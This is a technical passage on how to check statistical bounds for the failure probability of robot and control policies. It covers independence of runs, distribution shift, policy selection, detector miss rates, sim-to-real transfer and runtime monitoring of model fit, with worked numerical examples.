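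This is a forecast, not a bound, because the data cannot show that the trend continues. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always produces a harmful response. A random test of 10,000 prompts contains no such prompt 90% of the time, and the trend then looks the same as it would without the trick. But with the trick, the average failure probability is at least 0.00001, fifty times the forecast. A sound upper bound from the same 10,000 prompts cannot be much below 0.0003, about 1,500 times the forecast.

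The developer can check a forecast against results from a larger set of prompts. If the results on 100,000 new prompts fit the trend, a trick that appears once in 100,000 prompts becomes less plausible, though such a test would still miss it 37% of the time.

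## Checking the assumptions behind a bound

A false assumption can invalidate a bound even when the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer can quickly check the arithmetic behind "failure probability at most 0.003, with δ = 0.05", but must also examine how the tester obtained the runs to know whether the bound is valid.

### Independent runs

Runs stop being independent when they share something that affects failure, such as the weather, a worn gripper or a random seed. Suppose a delivery robot does 100 runs a day for ten days. Each day there is a 10% chance that the floor is wet, in which case the robot fails in 30% of its runs. It never fails on a dry floor, so $p = 0.03$. If all ten days are dry, the tester has 1,000 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.0030, a tenth of the true value. This happens with probability 35%, although the error budget was 5%.

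If there are failures, dependence shows up as clustering. Thirty independent failures would almost never all fall on the same day. A record without failures can't reveal dependence this way, so the reviewer has to ask what stayed the same from one run to the next. The tester can also treat each day as a single observation, scored from 0 to 1 by its failure rate. Ten days without failures then give an upper bound of 0.26. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 100 days would lower the bound to 0.030.

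In simulation, runs usually fail to be independent because of the random seed. If ten parallel processes start from the same seed, they produce ten copies of 100 runs. The log then lists 1,000 runs without a failure, but only 100 are distinct, so the correct upper bound is 0.030. A search for duplicate runs will reveal the mistake.

### Test conditions that match use

A bound for the test distribution $D$ carries over to another distribution $D'$ in use only if we know how the two are related. Suppose no condition is more than $W$ times as common in use as in testing. Then

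$$p(\pi, D') = \sum_x D'(x)\,F(x) \;\le\; W \sum_x D(x)\,F(x) = W\,p(\pi, D),$$

where $F(x)$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. With $W = 3$, an upper bound of 0.003 becomes 0.009. Conditions that never occurred in testing have no finite $W$, and the tester has to count them all as failures. If they make up 1% of use and the rest matches the tests, the bound is about 0.013.

A tester who kept records of the start conditions can see a shift in them, but a shift in camera images is harder to see. Peper and colleagues check for one using the interval MDP they built from perception data. They collect position estimates in the new environment and check how well the estimates in each tile fit the old probability ranges. For each tile, they start with a count of one for every possible size of error and add the observed counts. These totals define a Bayesian distribution over the tile's true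 error probabilities. They draw many sets of probabilities from this distribution, and the tile's score is the share of sets that lie entirely within the old ranges. The starting counts matter when data are scarce. In their example of a tile with 28 observations and 11 sizes of error, the starting counts make up 11 of the 39 counts.

The score for the whole environment is the median over the tiles. Peper and colleagues tested this on the agent that has to reach a waypoint, with 1,000 runs in each environment. They created the shift by adding a constant bias to the agent's estimates of the waypoint's position. Four of their fourteen data sets had no bias, and the table shows three of the ten with a bias.

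| Bias | Observed success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0.0000 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 | 0.0000 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but the task was easy because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the model's lower bound of 0.58. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them either way. The results therefore don't show how the score responds to a moderate shift, where a tester would most need it.

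The median score also isn't the probability that the old bound still holds. Almost half the tiles could score 0 without pulling the median down to 0, and the policy might spend most of its time in those tiles. Peper and colleagues state their guarantee only for their most conservative method, which uses the lowest score of any tile. Even the lowest score is too high, because the old bound relies on every tile fitting at once. The method treats the tiles as independent, so the probability that they all fit is the product of their scores. If all 576 tiles scored 0.75, it would be about $10^{-72}$. Wider ranges would raise the scores, but they would also loosen the bound on failure.

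### One policy, chosen before the test

A policy can change during testing because it keeps learning, because a vendor updates a remote service, or because engineers fix each failure and keep adding runs to the same count. The result then describes a mixture of versions. If the first 500 of 1,000 failure-free runs used an older version, the upper bound for the current one is 0.0060 instead of 0.0030. To detect a change, the tester can compare checksums of the weights from before and after the test. For a remote service, the tester can replay a fixed set of observations and compare the actions.

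Selecting which policy to report can cause a less visible error. Suppose a tester runs each of 20 policies 1,000 times and reports only the one with the lowest upper bound, and all 20 have a true failure probability of 0.005. Any policy with at most one failure gets a false bound, below 0.005. This happens to a given policy 4% of the time, within the 5% error rate allowed. But there is a 56% chance that it happens to at least one of the 20, in which case the reported bound is false.

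The Bonferroni correction gives each policy an error budget of $\delta/20 = 0.0025$, which makes the best of the 20 bounds safe to report. With this correction, 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0060, and recovering the uncorrected bound of 0.0030 takes about 2,000 such runs per policy. It usually takes fewer runs to pick the best policy from the first results and then test it alone on 1,000 fresh runs with the full error budget $\delta$.

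The number 20 has to include everything the tester could have reported, such as earlier checkpoints, other definitions of failure and batches discarded as faulty. A reviewer can't recover this number from the final log, which is a good reason to write down the test plan before testing starts.

### A correct failure detector

In large tests a program usually decides whether a run has failed. If it misses a fraction $m$ of failures, the recorded failure rate is at least $(1-m)\,p$, so an upper bound $U$ on the recorded rate gives

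$$p \le \frac{U}{1-m}.$$

If a detector misses 20% of failures, the tester divides the upper bound by 0.8. Three recorded failures in 1,000 runs then give an upper bound of just under 0.01 instead of 0.0077. Missed failures don't invalidate the lower bound, but false alarms can make it too high. If the detector flags 1% of successful runs as failures, a lower bound of 0.02 on the recorded failure rate implies a lower bound of only about 0.01 on the policy's failure probability.

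The 20% miss rate is normally an estimate too. Suppose it comes from 100 known failures, of which the detector missed 20. If the error budget is split equally between the two rates, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is 0.29 and the upper limit on the recorded failure rate is 0.0087. The combined bound is $0.0087/0.71 \approx 0.012$.

This assumes that the 100 known failures are typical. If they came from the detector's own list, the detector would have missed none of them. People can instead review runs chosen at random. If they find no unrecorded failure in about 370 runs, they can conclude, using half the error budget, that such failures occur in at most 1% of runs. The total bound is then $0.0087 + 0.01$, or about 0.019. This check also covers kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, but it is slow, since lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,700 reviews.

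### A state that holds everything relevant

Methods that work step by step assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails when the model leaves out a condition that persists between steps, such as battery charge or dirt on a lens. Methods that count failures over complete runs do not need this assumption.

Suppose a drone crashes if it misses an obstacle twice in a row. Its lens is dirty in 1% of runs, when it misses every obstacle, and it misses none in the other runs. The true failure probability is 0.01. A model that leaves out the dirt gives each look an independent 1% chance of a miss, so its failure probability is 0.0001. More data would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. In other models, the same omission makes the failure probability too high.

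The tester can detect the problem by splitting the data according to what happened earlier. In the drone example, a miss follows 1% of all looks but 100% of first misses. The tester can fix this by adding the missing variable to the state, or by widening the ranges until they contain the true probabilities for every value of that variable. For the drone, widening would give a range from 0 to 1.

### Learning a model and testing it

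If the system's state is hidden, a program can try to reconstruct it from the history of inputs and outputs. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, do this for systems such as a messaging protocol that occasionally crashes, to find the inputs that make a given event, such as a crash, most likely. Their program treats two histories as the same state if similar outputs follow both, using Hoeffding's inequality to judge similarity. It then goes through four steps.

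1. Build an MDP from the states and transition frequencies found so far.
2. Use a model checker to find the strategy for choosing inputs that maximises the event's probability in this MDP.
3. Run that strategy on the real system and compare the observed frequency with the model's probability, using a t-test.
4. If they differ significantly, look for a history that explains the difference and return to step 1. Otherwise, compare the model and the system on random inputs, and stop if no difference appears.

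The resulting estimates were usually close to the true values on benchmarks with 16 to 471 states. Shijubo and colleagues also prove that the learned MDP converges to the real system in the limit if the system has finitely many states and its outputs always reveal which transition occurred. But this proof doesn't bound the error when the program stops.

The t-test doesn't provide one either. Suppose the learned model puts the crash probability at 0.01, and 4 of 200 real runs crash. The observed rate of 0.02 is only one standard error away, so the model passes. Yet the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the same runs is 0.005 to 0.050, so the true probability could be five times the model's prediction. With fewer runs, the test gets easier to pass, whereas a bound gets wider. Like the Wald interval, the t-test fails when no run crashes, because the observed spread is then 0.

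The runs in step 3 could give a proper interval if the tester chose the number of runs in advance. That interval would apply to only one strategy, which may not be the worst one for the real system, so it would give a lower bound on the highest crash probability but no upper bound.

### A faithful simulator

Simulated runs bound the failure probability in the simulator. The upper bound still holds in reality if the simulator is too harsh, but it can be too low if the simulator is too lenient, for example with too much grip or too little sensor noise. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* derives the same asymmetry for real-world testing, where simulator errors increase the amount of real data needed only when the simulator is too lenient.

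*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two ways to correct for such errors. One is to assume a limit on how much worse the robot can perform in reality than in simulation and add it to the bound, but the tester must then justify that limit. The other is to run paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same task from the same start in simulation and in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get valid bounds on real performance.

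In a simple version of the paired method, the tester writes the real failure probability as

$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + \mathbb{E}\,[\text{real outcome} - \text{simulated outcome}],$$

with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and bounds each term with half of the error budget. Suppose 100 pairs agree every time. The second term is then at most 0.036. The table compares the resulting upper bounds with those from the 100 real trials alone.

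| Failures in 10,000 simulated runs | Failures in 100 real runs | Upper bound, real runs only | Upper bound, paired method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Simulation helps most when failures are common. For a policy that rarely fails, it helps little or not at all, because ruling out a rare disagreement between simulated and real outcomes takes as many real trials as ruling out a rare failure.

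Pairing can also correct for a large error if it is predictable. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, the ideal simulator for this method differs from reality by the same amount in every trial, however large that amount is.

Methods that work step by step need a limit on the simulator's error at each step. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a limit for every state and action, with a separate error probability for each coordinate of the state. The tester adds these probabilities, as in the Bonferroni correction, and can then widen the model's transitions by the limits.

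### Monitoring the model during use

A model that fitted during testing can stop fitting when parts wear out or the surroundings change. A monitor checks for this by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in use.

In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each prediction, for example with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Lower is better. A model that gives a 0.9 probability that the next step is safe scores 0.02 if it is safe and 1.62 if it is unsafe. The monitor keeps a confidence sequence for the average expected score so far, and the sequence stays valid even if the environment changes.

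The score is hard to interpret alone. The model above averages 0.5 if steps are really safe only 70% of the time, but a perfect model of a fair coin also averages 0.5. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare two models on the same observations. They corrupted eight benchmark Markov chains and measured how many observations the monitor took to distinguish each corrupted version from the original. It took about 29 to 52 when they inverted the probabilities. When they added mild noise, it took 71 to 105 on five of the chains and had reached no decision after 1,000 on the other three.

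An average can also hide a single important error. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, the model gives a 0.9 probability of staying safe, but the true probability is 0 because a supposedly closed set of states has an exit. They suggest giving more weight to transitions out of such sets. Their monitors need to observe the full state.

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test directly whether a system still fits an interval MDP. They use the betting game again, with bets that are fair or unfavourable under every distribution within the ranges, and raise an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

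In their main example, an agent moves along a line, and the model gives each intended move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind from the left changes this to 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left. When the agent tries to move right, the gambler can multiply the wealth by 1.1 if it succeeds and by 0.4 if it does not. Within the model's ranges the average factor is at most

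$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995 .$$

If the agent always tries to move right in the wind, the wealth grows by about 4.5% per step and reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

A real monitor has no information about the wind and has to learn what to bet on. For an agent that chooses left 90% of the time, a gambler who knew the true probabilities would need about 130 steps on average. A monitor that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100 steps, and one that used only the predicted probabilities, like Henzinger and colleagues' monitor, needed about 1,200. Kurečka and colleagues' monitor also used the agent's position, which let it combine evidence from all cells, and it needed about 350.

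They ran a version without positions on 23 environments. Among the runs in which the fully informed gambler raised an alarm within 10,000 steps, this version missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learned transitions separately missed 21.5%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model fits, especially for states that the system seldom visits. An alarm means the model is probably wrong somewhere, but the error may not affect the failure probability.

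Anyone reporting the false-alarm limit should also state whether it applies to each run or to all runs together. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned function that a safety proof relies on. It limits the probability of a false alarm within each run and allows updates to the policy only between runs. With a limit of 0.05 per run, 1,000 runs could produce about 50 false alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what signal and threshold to use for each assumption, how to respond and by when, and who is responsible. It warns that monitors also fail, for example because of outdated data or too many alerts.

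### Auditing the code

Even if every assumption holds, the program that computes the bounds may contain a mistake. To check for this, the tester can run it on simulated systems whose failure probability is known. For example, the tester could run 1,000 complete test campaigns at $\delta = 0.05$ and count those in which the reported bounds exclude the true value at any point. A correct program should produce at most 50 such campaigns on average, and more than 70 less than 1% of the time.

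Each campaign has to include the stopping rule, because a program that recomputes an ordinary 95% interval at ten looks passes an audit that checks only the last look of a fixed schedule. The same program has about 190 misses when the audit covers every look.

The audit also needs test systems with several values of $p$, because coverage varies with $p$. These should include values close to 0 and values near ½, where Hoeffding's interval has the least slack that could mask a mistake. For interval MDPs, the tester can use small models whose answers are easy to work out by hand, such as the doorway robot that creeps and fails with probability 0.04. At least one model should contain a loop in which a run can wait forever.

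Kueffner and colleagues used hypothesis tests to check how often each of their methods was correct, and compared the results with those of a separate program written in another language. Kurečka and colleagues ran their monitors 300 times on each of 148 cases in which the model was correct, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case.

Simulation cannot check very small error probabilities. A program that divides $\delta$ over 10,000 transitions allows each range an error probability of 0.000005, and 1,000 campaigns would almost never produce a miss even if the true miss rate were ten times that. For a single range with a fixed number of samples, the tester can instead add up the exact binomial probabilities of all the counts that lead to a miss.

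The audit may be too weak to find a bug. To check, the tester can insert a known one, such as using the full error budget at every look, and confirm that the number of misses rises.
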